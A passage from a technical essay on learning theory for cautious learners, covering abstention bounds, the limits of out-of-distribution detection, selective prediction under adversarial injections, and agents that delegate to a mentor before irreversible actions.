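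The abstention rate can become small even if the learner never stops abstaining. Suppose the number of distinct requests in the first n is about 10√n. After 10,000 requests, the learner has abstained about 1,000 times and abstains on about 5% of incoming requests. After a million, it has abstained about 10,000 times, and the rate is about 0.5%. A help desk could probably tolerate that rate, as long as the distribution of requests stays the same.

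### Sixty features, ten of which matter

Suppose each situation has 60 yes-or-no features, each set by a fair coin flip. There are 2⁶⁰ possible situations, about 1.2 × 10¹⁸. Even after a billion observations, the probability that the next situation repeats an old one is below 10⁻⁹. A learner that only memorizes whole situations would abstain almost every time.

If the label depends on only ten of the features, the learner may need to abstain far fewer times, but the number depends heavily on whether it knows which ten.

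| What the learner assumes | How situations arise | Limit on abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any sequence | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Ten known features matter | Any sequence | 1,024 |
| Ten unknown features matter, one learner per subset | Any sequence | 7.7 × 10¹³ |
| Ten unknown features matter, best possible learner | Any sequence | 9.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Ten unknown features matter, enumeration | Fair coins | about 755,000, with 95% probability |

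With ten known features, the learner memorizes the label for each of their 1,024 patterns and ignores everything else. After 10,000 random situations, it abstains on about one in every 17,500 situations, even though nearly every one is still new.

If the learner doesn't know which ten features matter, it can use the union algorithm of Li and colleagues, which combines separate KWIK learners, as in the example with ten theories. There are about 75 billion ways to choose ten features from 60. With one memorizing learner for each choice, the limits add up to about 7.7 × 10¹³. Nearly all of this total comes from not knowing which differences between situations matter.

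A different learner can lower the limit. Any rule on ten yes-or-no features, coded as 0 and 1, can be written as a weighted sum of products of up to ten features. The 60 features have about 9.3 × 10¹⁰ such products. The learner can treat each product as a coordinate and solve for the weights, as in the navigation example, so it abstains at most once per product.

No learner that never errs can do better in the worst case. Suppose the environment presents every situation with at most ten features switched on, starting with none, then one, then two, and labels each one "no". For each new situation, two rules fit all the earlier labels: "always no" and "yes whenever all the features switched on here are on". They disagree about the new situation, so the learner has to abstain every time. At one question per second, getting through all the situations would take nearly 3,000 years.

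This sequence is very different from random situations. By a standard result about polynomials, two different rules that each depend on at most ten features disagree on at least one in 1,024 of the possible situations. Any given wrong rule therefore fits m random situations with probability at most (1 − 1/1,024)ᵐ. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁶¹ rules, so after about 755,000 situations the probability that any wrong rule remains is below 5%. Once no wrong rule remains, enumeration never abstains again, even though almost certainly no situation has occurred twice.

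So abstentions can become rare even when no situation repeats, but the calculation assumes the coins are independent. If two features have always occurred together, as sunshine and Soviet tanks did in the parable, the learner still has to abstain the first time one appears without the other.

### Learning which features matter from noisy data

With noisy labels, finding the right subset of features is like finding the good expert among the 100 who predict a person's answers. The bound from that example is of order (k/ε²) ln(k/δ), where k is the number of candidates. Diuk, Li and Leffler (2009) prove in *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning* that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor when the candidates are arbitrary. An earlier algorithm for finding the relevant features had a bound with k² in place of k.

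Removing the extra factor of k is a large improvement, but the bound still grows with k, the number of subsets. For subsets of ten features out of 60, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the new bound is about 2 × 10¹⁴, ignoring constants and the abstentions needed to learn a rule for each subset. The old bound was about 10¹¹ times larger.

The method works well when there are few candidates. Diuk and colleagues tested it on a small LEGO robot that had to reach a goal on a floor with two kinds of terrain. On one kind, the commands for left and right were swapped, as were those for forward and backward. The robot had four possible ways to divide the floor into terrains, only one of which was correct. It found the correct one, and only a robot that was given that division from the start did better. A robot that combined all four divisions also learned to reach the goal eventually, but it had to learn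 about many more kinds of terrain and did much worse until then. A robot with a wrong division never learned to reach the goal.

### The convex-hull argument

Novelty can also be defined geometrically. The convex hull of the training data is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. Under a common definition, prediction inside the hull is interpolation and prediction outside it is extrapolation.

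Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that new data in more than 100 dimensions almost never fall inside the hull of the training data. They cite a theorem that, for points spread uniformly over a high-dimensional ball, most new points fall outside the hull until there are about 2^(d/2)/d training points, where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 100, this is about 11 trillion. They also tested images from ImageNet, a standard collection, which a trained network represented in 512 dimensions. Using just 30 of those dimensions, they found only about 1% of the test images inside the hull of a million training images. They concluded that successful networks extrapolate all the time, so extrapolation in this sense is a poor predictor of failure.

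Others had already made the geometric point. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) observed that generalization in high dimensions requires extrapolation even when training and test data come from the same source, and credited this point to a 2009 textbook. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) called the hull "ultimately useless" when there are more dimensions than observations. *Over-parameterization* (2022) agreed that image classifiers extrapolate but described the extent as "significant yet limited".

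Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that the high dimension is only apparent. If training points lie at both ends of an arc, a point in the middle is outside their hull in the plane, but it is between them when we measure position along the arc. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the 128-dimensional activity of small image classifiers to four or eight numbers with almost no loss of accuracy. Most test images then fell inside the hull. Closeness to individual training points predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did.

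Neither the hull of past situations nor the distance from them determines whether a KWIK learner can answer. If the PINs 4999 and 5001 have failed, the learner still abstains on 5000, which lies between them, because it may be the correct one. In the example with 60 features, each situation is a corner of a 60-dimensional cube, so every new situation is outside the hull of all the others, but a learner that has identified the rule still answers correctly.

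*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses "hyperpolation" for prediction outside the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that runs through the data. In the navigation example, [0, 1, 1] is outside the line through [1, 1, 1] and [1, 0, 0], so predicting its cost counts as hyperpolation. The learner still calculates that cost by subtraction, because it assumes that costs are linear.

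### Can a learner detect that an input is from a new source?

A designer might add a separate detector that flags unfamiliar inputs before the KWIK learner answers. Researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The detector trains only on ordinary inputs but later has to recognize inputs from a source it has never seen.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, showed that this is impossible without restrictions on the two sources. The simplest obstacle is overlap, where the same input can come from either source. The detector should accept such an input if the new source is rare and flag it if the new source is common. The training data are the same in both cases, so no detector can be right in both.

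In an extended version of the paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that detection can remain unlearnable without the overlap, even when the class of detectors has a finite VC dimension, which would be enough for ordinary PAC learning. The proof applies if the class can flag any single input and can also accept arbitrarily many inputs. If the absence of overlap is the only assumption, detection is learnable for standard fully connected networks only when there are finitely many possible inputs. Inputs made up of 60 yes-or-no features meet this condition, but a detector could still need an impractical number of examples.

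Fang and colleagues also show when detection is learnable. Suppose the designer considers only finitely many ordinary sources and the input space is bounded. Then detection is learnable if and only if, for each ordinary source, some single detector does almost as well as possible on that source's inputs and on every new source that might accompany it. This condition rules out harmful surprises by assumption, and they conclude that we should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

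Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, allow the number of examples needed to depend on the particular sources. They show that detection can be impossible even when ordinary and new inputs don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture from the earlier work. Detection becomes possible if the two kinds of input are always more than a known distance τ apart. The detector applies enumeration's unanimity rule to sources, accepting an input only if no new source compatible with the training data could have produced it. Here, that means accepting any input within τ of a training example.

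The number of examples the detector needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A d-dimensional cube with sides of length 10τ has room for 10ᵈ points that are all more than τ apart. If ordinary inputs are spread evenly over these points, an example at one point never helps the detector accept inputs at another, so it flags ordinary inputs at a rate equal to the missing mass. In 20 dimensions, it would need on the order of 10²⁰ examples before it accepted most ordinary inputs.

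Garov and Chaudhuri also show that detection is possible if ordinary inputs fill a convex region with a continuous distribution and new inputs always fall outside it. The unanimity rule then accepts exactly the convex hull of the training data. The hull is therefore useful here, but in the 100-dimensional ball, the detector would flag most ordinary inputs until it had seen trillions of examples.

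Detectors do much better than this on many benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and the benchmarks may have favourable properties that the worst-case theorems do not assume.

### What practical detectors measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common detectors don't measure whether an input comes from a new source. Many detectors start from a classifier trained on ordinary data. Some flag inputs when the classifier's prediction among the known labels is uncertain. Others flag inputs whose features (the numbers the classifier computes from an image before assigning a label) are far from those of the training data.

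Both methods can fail because the classifier learns only the features that help it separate the known classes. In one experiment, a network was trained to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with its features for cats, since its training had never required it to tell them apart. A distance-based detector scored 0.537 at distinguishing the dogs from the known classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A dog is an outcome outside the label set, and the classifier may confidently label it a cat.

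Even when the network has learned useful features, the detector lacks information about which ones to use. Li, Lu and colleagues gave a distance-based detector the combinations of features that best distinguished a particular set of new images, which raised its score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one set made the detector worse on others, so a designer can't choose them before knowing what kind of novelty will appear. This is the same problem as with the 60 features, except that the detector receives no labels to help it find the relevant ones.

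*CORE* (2026) identifies the same weakness in detectors that use only the classifier's output scores, which can't flag a new input that produces a confident answer. In its tests, the performance of feature-based detectors also depended heavily on the type of network. It proposes combining confidence with a score for the part of the features that doesn't affect the classifier's output. Combining the two can catch more cases, but Li, Lu and colleagues argue that no such hybrid can recover a distinction the network never learned to represent.

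A better detector of new sources still wouldn't be enough to determine when the learner should ask for a label. A cartoon cat comes from a different source than photographs of cats but has the same label, so asking about it may be unnecessary. The rule that assigns labels can also change while the inputs stay the same, and no detector that uses only inputs can find that change.

### When the concepts themselves break down

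Some alignment researchers worry about model splintering, which happens when the terms used to describe the world stop being adequate. For example, a simple theory describes a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature. In a more accurate theory, the behaviour also depends on which gas it is, so one description splits into many. Moral concepts can split too. People once treated honour as a single thing to pursue, but it now covers several more specific ideas, and it isn't obvious how a goal of promoting honour should apply to each.

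A KWIK learner can miss this kind of novelty. If its inputs don't record which gas is in the container, nitrogen and oxygen look the same, so it may treat a new situation as an exact repeat and give the old answer. Even the learner that assumes nothing about the rule makes this mistake, because it assumes that identical descriptions have identical labels.

Adding the missing feature lets the learner ask, but the mentor may not have an answer. If a robot is supposed to put one block on top of another and instead flips a block over, anyone can see that it has failed. But people may disagree or be undecided about which modern idea best preserves the value of honour. The label then records a decision the mentor has just made and may make differently tomorrow, whereas the KWIK protocol assumes that a correct label already existed.

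One critic argued that model splintering and unfamiliar inputs are different problems. A classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs may fail on a white cat even though its concepts haven't changed. The critic thought that measures of uncertainty could prevent many failures of both kinds but wouldn't catch every bad situation. The proponent replied that detection is a matter of degree, and was more interested in how a system should extend its old concepts once it notices a problem. Extending them may require much less than a complete theory. For example, a robot that sorts objects into two bins doesn't need a perfect definition of either category if people remove the strange objects first.

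## Counting only needless abstentions when the inputs shift

A KWIK learner that receives a stream of strange inputs may abstain on all of them. Its designer probably wants this, but each abstention counts towards the abstention bound. The alternative is to count mistakes on all inputs but abstentions only on ordinary ones. Many classes with no finite abstention bound then become learnable, though usually only if some mistakes are allowed.

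### The adversarial injection model

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, had in mind a doctor who sees symptoms outside her field, or a self-driving car in weather it never met in training. Both should hand over to someone else, and nobody would count this as a failure. In their model, an adversary first picks a distribution of ordinary inputs and a true rule h* from H. Each round then has four steps:

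1. The adversary decides whether to inject an input.
2. If it injects, it may choose any input at all. Otherwise, nature draws an ordinary input from the distribution. The adversary has to decide before it sees this draw.
3. The learner sees the input, but not where it came from, and answers 0, 1 or ⊥.
4. The learner sees the true label, whether or not it abstained.

The adversary may inject any number of inputs, but it can't falsify labels. The learner's total error is the number of wrong predictions on any input plus needless abstentions, meaning abstentions on ordinary inputs. The learner can count its mistakes, but it gets no feedback on which abstentions were needless.

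### Why a finite VC dimension is enough

Suppose again that a drug is safe up to some unknown dose, which can be any real number. An adversary can keep presenting doses between the highest known to be safe and the lowest known to be unsafe, so the class of possible thresholds has infinite Littlestone dimension and no finite abstention bound. No threshold makes a higher dose safe and a lower one unsafe, so the class can't label two doses in every possible way, and its VC dimension is only 1.

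In the injection model, plain enumeration makes no mistakes on this class, and it abstains on an ordinary dose only if the dose falls in the gap. Among the first n ordinary doses, the newest can fall in the gap only if it is the highest safe dose or the lowest unsafe one. Each of the n doses was equally likely to come last, so this has probability at most 2/n. Injected doses can only narrow the gap. Over a million rounds, the expected number of needless abstentions is therefore at most about 28, however many doses the adversary injects.

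Enumeration fails on slightly richer classes. Suppose the drug works only within some unknown range of doses. As long as every label has been "no effect", any new dose might lie in a tiny effective range that contains none of the earlier doses. Enumeration therefore abstains on every new dose, even an ordinary one. This is the same difficulty as in the PIN problem, and it arises here in a class of VC dimension 2.

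A bolder learner answers "no effect" until it makes its one mistake, then switches to enumeration. From then on, the only doses in doubt lie near the two ends of the range, where an ordinary dose falls with probability at most 4/n. That comes to about 53 needless abstentions in a million rounds. Goel and colleagues extend this approach to every class with a finite VC dimension. Their learner risks a mistake when a mistake would be very informative, and abstains otherwise.

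### Measuring uncertainty by shattering

To apply this rule, the learner needs a measure of how much it still doesn't know. We assume for now that it knows the ordinary distribution. A set of hypotheses shatters k inputs if it can label them in all 2ᵏ ways. For a version space V, let ρₖ(V) be the probability that V shatters k fresh draws from the ordinary distribution. For example, ρ₁(V) is the probability that the remaining hypotheses disagree about the next ordinary input. If the class has VC dimension d, ρₖ(V) is zero for every k above d.

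Goel and colleagues' learner tracks one of these probabilities at a time, starting with ρ_d and moving down a level whenever the current one becomes tiny. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, combine them into a single number,

Θ(V) = 1 + βρ₁(V) + β²ρ₂(V) + … + βᵈρ_d(V),

where the designer chooses β, and Θ(V) is 0 if V is empty. When an input x arrives, the learner splits V into V₀, the hypotheses that label x as 0, and V₁, those that label it as 1. If Θ(V₀) and Θ(V₁) are both above three quarters of Θ(V), it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label whose half has the larger Θ.

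In the drug example, suppose ordinary doses are uniform between 0 and 1 and the gap has length g. Then Θ is 1 + βg. With β set to a million, the learner answers whenever the gap is longer than a millionth, and it chooses the answer that fits the larger part of the gap. Each mistake cuts the gap at least in half. After about 20 mistakes, an ordinary dose almost never lands in the gap, so the learner can abstain on doses there with few needless abstentions.

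The general limit on mistakes has a short proof. When the learner predicts wrongly, the true rule lies in the half with the smaller Θ, which is at most three quarters of Θ(V). So every mistake shrinks Θ by at least a quarter. Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ, and it never falls below 1 because the true rule stays in V. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

d·ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3). ∎

For the abstentions, suppose V₀ and V₁ both shatter the same k inputs. Then V shatters those inputs together with x. It follows that

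Θ(V₀) + Θ(V₁) ≤ Θ(V) + E(x),

where E(x) adds up, over all k below d, βᵏ times the probability that V shatters x together with k fresh ordinary inputs. If the learner abstains, the left side is more than 1.5 times Θ(V), so E(x) must exceed half of Θ(V). But when x is itself an ordinary draw, the average of E(x) is ρ₁(V) + βρ₂(V) + … + βᵈ⁻¹ρ_d(V), which is at most Θ(V)/β. A quantity that is never negative can exceed half of Θ(V) with probability at most 2/β if its average is that small. Over T rounds, the expected number of needless abstentions is at most 2T/β. ∎

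Setting β = T gives at most d·ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3) mistakes and at most two needless abstentions in expectation. For d = 10 and a million rounds, these bounds are about 480 and 2, compared with roughly 1,400 and 60 for Goel and colleagues' bounds. Making β a hundred times larger raises the bound on mistakes to about 640 and makes the probability of any needless abstention during the run at most 2%.

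An error rate of 480 in a million is low, but the adversary can choose where the errors occur and may place them on the inputs where they do the most harm.

### Which labels the learner has to see

The learners from Goel and colleagues and from Blanchard and colleagues both keep the same guarantees even if the label stays hidden after every abstention. Blanchard and colleagues' learner discards hypotheses only after a mistake, so it never uses any other labels.

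Under the KWIK protocol, which shows labels only after ⊥, this learner would never hear about its mistakes, and an adversary could repeat the first one in every round. The guarantee therefore suits systems whose errors soon come to light. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which branch of a program will run, starts work on it, and finds out moments later whether it guessed right. It doesn't suit a system whose mentor speaks only when asked, unless the mentor also reviews the predictions. (Enumeration on thresholds does work with KWIK's labels, because it learns only from doses on which it abstained.)

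### When the learner doesn't know what is ordinary

A learner rarely knows the exact distribution of ordinary inputs, so it might estimate ρ₁ from its history by setting aside each example in turn and checking whether the others determine its label. The adversary can distort this estimate by injecting a thousand copies of one input. Each copy determines the label of the others, so the estimate falls towards zero while the learner's real uncertainty stays the same.

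*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that the loss is unavoidable, even for a class of VC dimension 1. One such class is defined on a tree in which every node has 1,000 children. Each hypothesis picks one path from the root to a leaf, labels the nodes on it "yes", and labels all other nodes "no". If two nodes are on the same path, no hypothesis labels the upper one "no" and the lower one "yes". If they are on separate branches, no hypothesis labels both "yes", so the class never shatters two nodes.

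The adversary picks a random path and divides a million rounds into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. In the first block, every input is a random child of the root. In the second, every input is a random child of the next node on the path, and so on. Exactly one child in each block lies on the path. The adversary also picks one block at random, leaves the inputs in that block ordinary, and injects all the others. Every block looks the same to the learner.

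If the learner abstains, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the ordinary block. If it predicts the label of an unseen child before the child on the path has appeared, it is wrong with probability at least 1 in 1,000. A mistake doesn't help it later, because the next block uses new nodes. The learner faces this choice in a sizeable share of the rounds, and either option adds about 1/√T to its expected error, so its total error grows at least in proportion to √T. A learner that always abstains makes 1,000 needless abstentions. A learner that answers "no" for every unfamiliar child makes about 632 mistakes, since the child on the path appears in about 63% of blocks. A learner given the ordinary distribution would answer "no" in the ordinary block, abstain in the other 999, and make at most one mistake.

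Edelman and Goel also give a learner for straight boundaries in the plane whose total error grows like T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. In the same month, Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension. Their learner can't tell which past examples were ordinary, so it builds a predictor from each of many possible selections of them, at least one of which contains only ordinary examples, and combines the predictors. At the best setting, its total error grows like T^(3/4). They also showed that a learner has to trade one kind of error for the other, because for any α between 0 and 1, some adversary forces either T^α/32 mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 needless abstentions.

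Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap between these upper and lower bounds for the case where the adversary fixes its injections in advance. Their learner calls a subset of past examples unresolved if the hypotheses that fit all the other examples could still label the subset in every possible way. In the simplest version, each unresolved subset of k examples adds βᵏ to a total, with β now a small number, and the learner applies the same three-quarters rule to this total without estimating probabilities. Copies of an old input can't dilute the total, because the learner never divides by the length of the history.

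A new example can raise the total by at most a factor of 1 + β, and a mistake cuts it by at least a quarter. The total starts at 1 and never falls below 1, so the learner makes at most about 3.5βT mistakes. Any history contains at most about 2d/β examples on which the learner would have abstained if they had come last. Ordinary examples arrive in random order, so the learner abstains on the i-th one with probability at most about 2d/(βi). Summing these probabilities over the run gives a factor of log T, which the full version removes by giving older examples more weight.

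The designer can therefore choose any α with 0 ≤ α < 1 and get on the order of T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) needless abstentions. Blanchard and colleagues prove, using d copies of the tree, that no learner can improve on this tradeoff by more than a constant factor for every class. The smallest possible total of mistakes and needless abstentions grows like √(dT).

| Result | What the learner knows | Growth of total error |
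|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | ordinary distribution | d² log T |
| Blanchard and colleagues | ordinary distribution | d log T |
| Yu and Blanchard | nothing; injections fixed in advance | d²T^(3/4), up to logarithms |
| Blanchard and colleagues | nothing; injections fixed in advance | √(dT) |
| Edelman and Goel, lower bound for d = 1 | nothing | at least √T |

The error limits are also much higher in absolute terms when the distribution is unknown. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the simplest version with β = √(d/T) makes at most about 10,900 mistakes and 39,000 expected needless abstentions, compared with 480 and 2 when the distribution is known. The matching lower bound contains a factor of 1/1,024, so at this size it guarantees only about three errors. The bounds therefore establish how fast the errors grow, but the actual number could fall anywhere in a wide range.

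In this setting, the learner doesn't see the label when it abstains. If it stored only the examples whose labels it saw, its own decisions would determine which examples it stored, and the argument about random order would fail. Blanchard and colleagues' learner therefore stores every input without its label, uses labels only after mistakes, and periodically restores the full hypothesis class. This adds a term of order d log³ T to the needless abstentions and otherwise changes the bounds only by constant factors.

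An adversary that reacts to the learner is a more serious problem, and is the relevant case for an agent whose actions influence what it sees next. The bounds for a known distribution still hold, but for an unknown distribution, Blanchard and colleagues need the class to have extra structure. Linear classifiers in p dimensions have this structure, but their bound on mistakes includes a term of order p⁵ log⁵ T, which for p = 10 and a million rounds is about 50 billion, ignoring constants. Nobody yet knows whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against such an adversary when the distribution is unknown.

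All of these learners may also be too slow to run. Computing the shattering measures typically takes time exponential in d, and Edelman and Goel point out that estimating the ones Goel and colleagues' learner uses could also require a number of samples exponential in d.

### Judging a whole test set at once

If the inputs arrive together, the learner can compare them with its training data before it answers. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) studied this case in *Beyond Perturbations*, three years before the injection model. The learner has labelled training examples from one distribution and unlabelled test examples from another, or from an adversary. It chooses which test examples to answer, and its errors count on the test set, but its rejections count only on inputs like those in training. For example, a system that learned to read lung scans before 2019 may have to reject most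 scans of patients with COVID-19, so no useful limit on rejections could include them.

The unlabelled test set is essential. Suppose a spammer finds one offensive image that a filter wrongly accepts, and sends it thousands of times. Each copy looks acceptable on its own, so the only sign of a problem is the number of copies in the test set.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier h. It then searches H for another hypothesis that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test set, counting only test examples Rejectron hasn't yet rejected. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree and searches again. Each successful search rejects more than a fraction ε of the test set, so the algorithm stops after fewer than 1/ε successful searches.

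When Rejectron stops, the examples that h answers incorrectly make up at most a fraction ε of the test set. Otherwise the search could have continued by finding the true rule, which also fits all the training examples. Rejectron never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects a new input from the same source. With a million training examples, a million test examples, d = 10 and 95% confidence, both the error rate and the rate of needless rejections are at most about 2%.

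These rates shrink like √(d/n) for n examples, up to logarithmic factors, whereas an ordinary learner achieves d/n when its test inputs come from the training distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes, even with unlimited unlabelled test data. In an experiment on handwritten letters, they also tested a version of the algorithm that ignores labels. Trained only on lower-case letters and tested on a mix of lower-case letters and capitals, it rejected mostly capitals. They warn that rejections can fall disproportionately on groups of people who are missing from the training data.

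The batch learner has an advantage over the online learner with an unknown distribution because it starts with examples known to be ordinary. In the tree example, such examples would have shown which block was ordinary.

Other researchers have treated abstentions differently. According to Blanchard and colleagues, Kalai and Kanade (2021) worked out the best tradeoff when every abstention carries a fixed penalty. Klivans and colleagues let the learner reject the entire test set if it appears to come from a different distribution, but otherwise require accurate answers on all of it. They hoped this coarser decision would allow faster algorithms. A selective learner can easily make this decision by rejecting the whole set when it would abstain on too many of its members. More surprisingly, Blanchard and colleagues report that Patel, Klivans and colleagues (2026) proved the converse, so the two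 models are equivalent, when the learner assumes nothing about the training distribution.

### When no hypothesis is exactly right

All the bounds so far assume realizability. If it fails, the shattering learner with a known distribution detects the failure, provided it sees the labels after its predictions. The proof of its mistake bound needs only a nonempty version space, so for d = 10 and a million rounds, it makes at most 481 mistakes before no hypothesis is left. Its bound on needless abstentions also holds until then, because that proof doesn't use the labels. After that, the learner has nothing to predict with.

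Random label errors are the mildest departure from this assumption. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, studied thresholds with a known distribution, where each label is wrong with a fixed probability below one half. Because any single label may be wrong, the learner abstains throughout the disputed gap and collects a batch of labels from its middle third. It then discards the thresholds that fit the batch much worse than the best one. This shortens the gap by at least a third, and the learner starts a new batch.

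Heinzler proves that this learner makes at most one more mistake, on average, than the true threshold does, and that its needless abstentions grow like log² T instead of log T. But the constants matter. With 10% of labels wrong and a million rounds, the upper bound is about 28,000 needless abstentions, a thousand times the bound without noise. Heinzler calls this setting agnostic but still assumes that the true threshold is in the class.

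Goldwasser and colleagues allow misspecification in the batch model, assuming that some hypothesis in H has an error rate of at most η on both the training and the test distribution, and that the learner knows η. Even then, no learner can guarantee a total of errors and needless rejections below the order of √η, and Rejectron comes close to this limit. If the best hypothesis is wrong 1% of the time, the total may be about 10%, ignoring constants. Without a shift in the inputs, a learner with enough data could get close to 1%.

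To see where the square root comes from, suppose that ten rare types of patient each make up 1% of the training data, and that the test set consists of these ten types in equal numbers. All the training labels for one type are wrong, and the learner doesn't know which type. The hypothesis that is right about every type has an error rate of 1% in training and zero on the test set. If the learner trusts its training labels, it is wrong on 10% of the test set. If it rejects all ten types, it needlessly rejects 10% of ordinary patients.

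In the injection model, a small amount of misspecification can destroy the guarantee. Suppose H contains a single rule, which is wrong on a random 1% of a vast number of possible inputs. In each round, the adversary injects an input with probability one half, always choosing one on which the rule is wrong. Nearly every input is new, and the learner cannot tell whether the adversary injected it. Whether the learner follows the rule or predicts the opposite, it is wrong about half the time. If it abstains, the abstention is needless half the time.

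Over a million rounds, the learner's expected total error is therefore at least about 495,000, even though its only hypothesis is correct on 99% of ordinary inputs and the learner may know their distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the best hypothesis to make few errors on the test set as well. An agnostic guarantee for the inputs that actually arrive would still hold, but only because the hypothesis itself makes about 505,000 mistakes.

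## Agents that ask for help before irreversible actions

An error rate of 480 in a million is good for a classifier, but an agent may be unable to recover from its first mistake. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example with two environments. In the first, an agent earns one point per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a second state where it earns nothing from then on, whatever it does. In the second environment, a and b are swapped. The two environments look the same until the agent acts, so an agent that has to learn by trying ends up in the zero-reward state with probability at least one half in one of them.

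Most reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible actions. Some results assume that the agent can always return to a good state or is occasionally reset. Others use a standard that depends only on how well the agent acts from its current state, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal because nothing it does there matters. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to meet this standard in broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random. An agent that must avoid traps needs to learn about them from someone who already knows about them.

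### Delegating until the hypotheses agree

In Kosoy's model, the agent can delegate a step to a mentor, who acts in its place while the agent watches. The agent has a finite list of N hypotheses, each specifying how the environment responds to actions and how likely the mentor is to take each action in each state. Kosoy assumes that one hypothesis is true and that the mentor is "sane". A sane mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and takes the best long-term action with probability greater than some ε.

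The agent works as follows:

1. At regular intervals, it draws a hypothesis at random according to their current probabilities, and plans to act optimally under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, it acts. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates the probabilities after every step, and deletes any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

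This applies enumeration's unanimity rule to safety. While the true hypothesis is on the list, any action that passes the check is one the mentor might actually take. A sane mentor never enters a trap, so the action is safe. The true hypothesis is rarely deleted. If all N hypotheses start with equal probability, the chance that the true one's probability ever falls below η is at most ηN. Each delegation also tends to be informative, because the hypothesis the agent drew gives the planned action a probability above ε, while some other hypothesis gives it zero.

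Averaged over the hypotheses, the probability of more than K delegations is at most

ηN + (1/ε + A) ln N/(Kη),

up to a constant factor, where A is the number of actions. With 100 hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.0001, this is 2% for K = 92 million, ignoring the constant. That is a lot of supervision, but the bound grows slowly with time. If the designer adjusts η properly, a planning horizon 10,000 times longer needs only about ten times as many delegations, and the agent's total loss compared with the best policy grows about a thousandfold.

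If the true hypothesis is missing from the list, the remaining ones can all agree on a wrong prediction, and the agent then enters the trap without delegating. The condition on the mentor is just as strict. If a human mentor has even a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal slip in some state, the true hypothesis gives the fatal action a positive probability, so the action can pass the check and the agent may take it on purpose.

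### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of hypotheses and environments that never return to the same state. Their agent ranks its world-models by posterior probability and selects them in order, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

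Suppose β is 95% and the four leading world-models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 12% and 3%. The agent considers the first three. One plan would earn 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 in them, and another would earn 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. An agent that maximizes its average reward chooses the first plan. The pessimistic agent chooses the second, because its worst case is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the first.

To decide whether to defer to its mentor, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posterior, then calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. It defers if this exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

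Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's models, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. They prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that its probability of deferring goes to zero. Deferring shows the agent the consequences of the mentor's behaviour, so the leading world-models come to agree about those consequences. The worst-case value of acting like the mentor then approaches its real value, and the agent has little to gain by asking. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time.

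Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, and imagine a world identical to the real one until E occurs, after which the reward is zero forever. If the agent's prior gives this doomed world probability w, then the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own action is at most

(1 − β)/w.

The proof rests on the fact that, until E happens, the doomed world predicts everything exactly as well as the real one, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities never changes. The posterior of the real world is also unlikely to fall far below its prior. The chance that it ever drops to a fraction 1/c of the prior is at most 1/c. So with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, the doomed world's posterior always stays above 1 − β, which means the agent can't leave it out of the set it considers. In that world, any plan that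 causes E now is worth zero. The agent therefore chooses a plan with a positive worst-case value, or defers if it has none. ∎

It is enough for the class to contain the doomed world, which it does if a program within the class's computing limits can check whether E has happened. The designer doesn't have to describe E or even be able to recognize it.

### The case for a universal prior, and its costs

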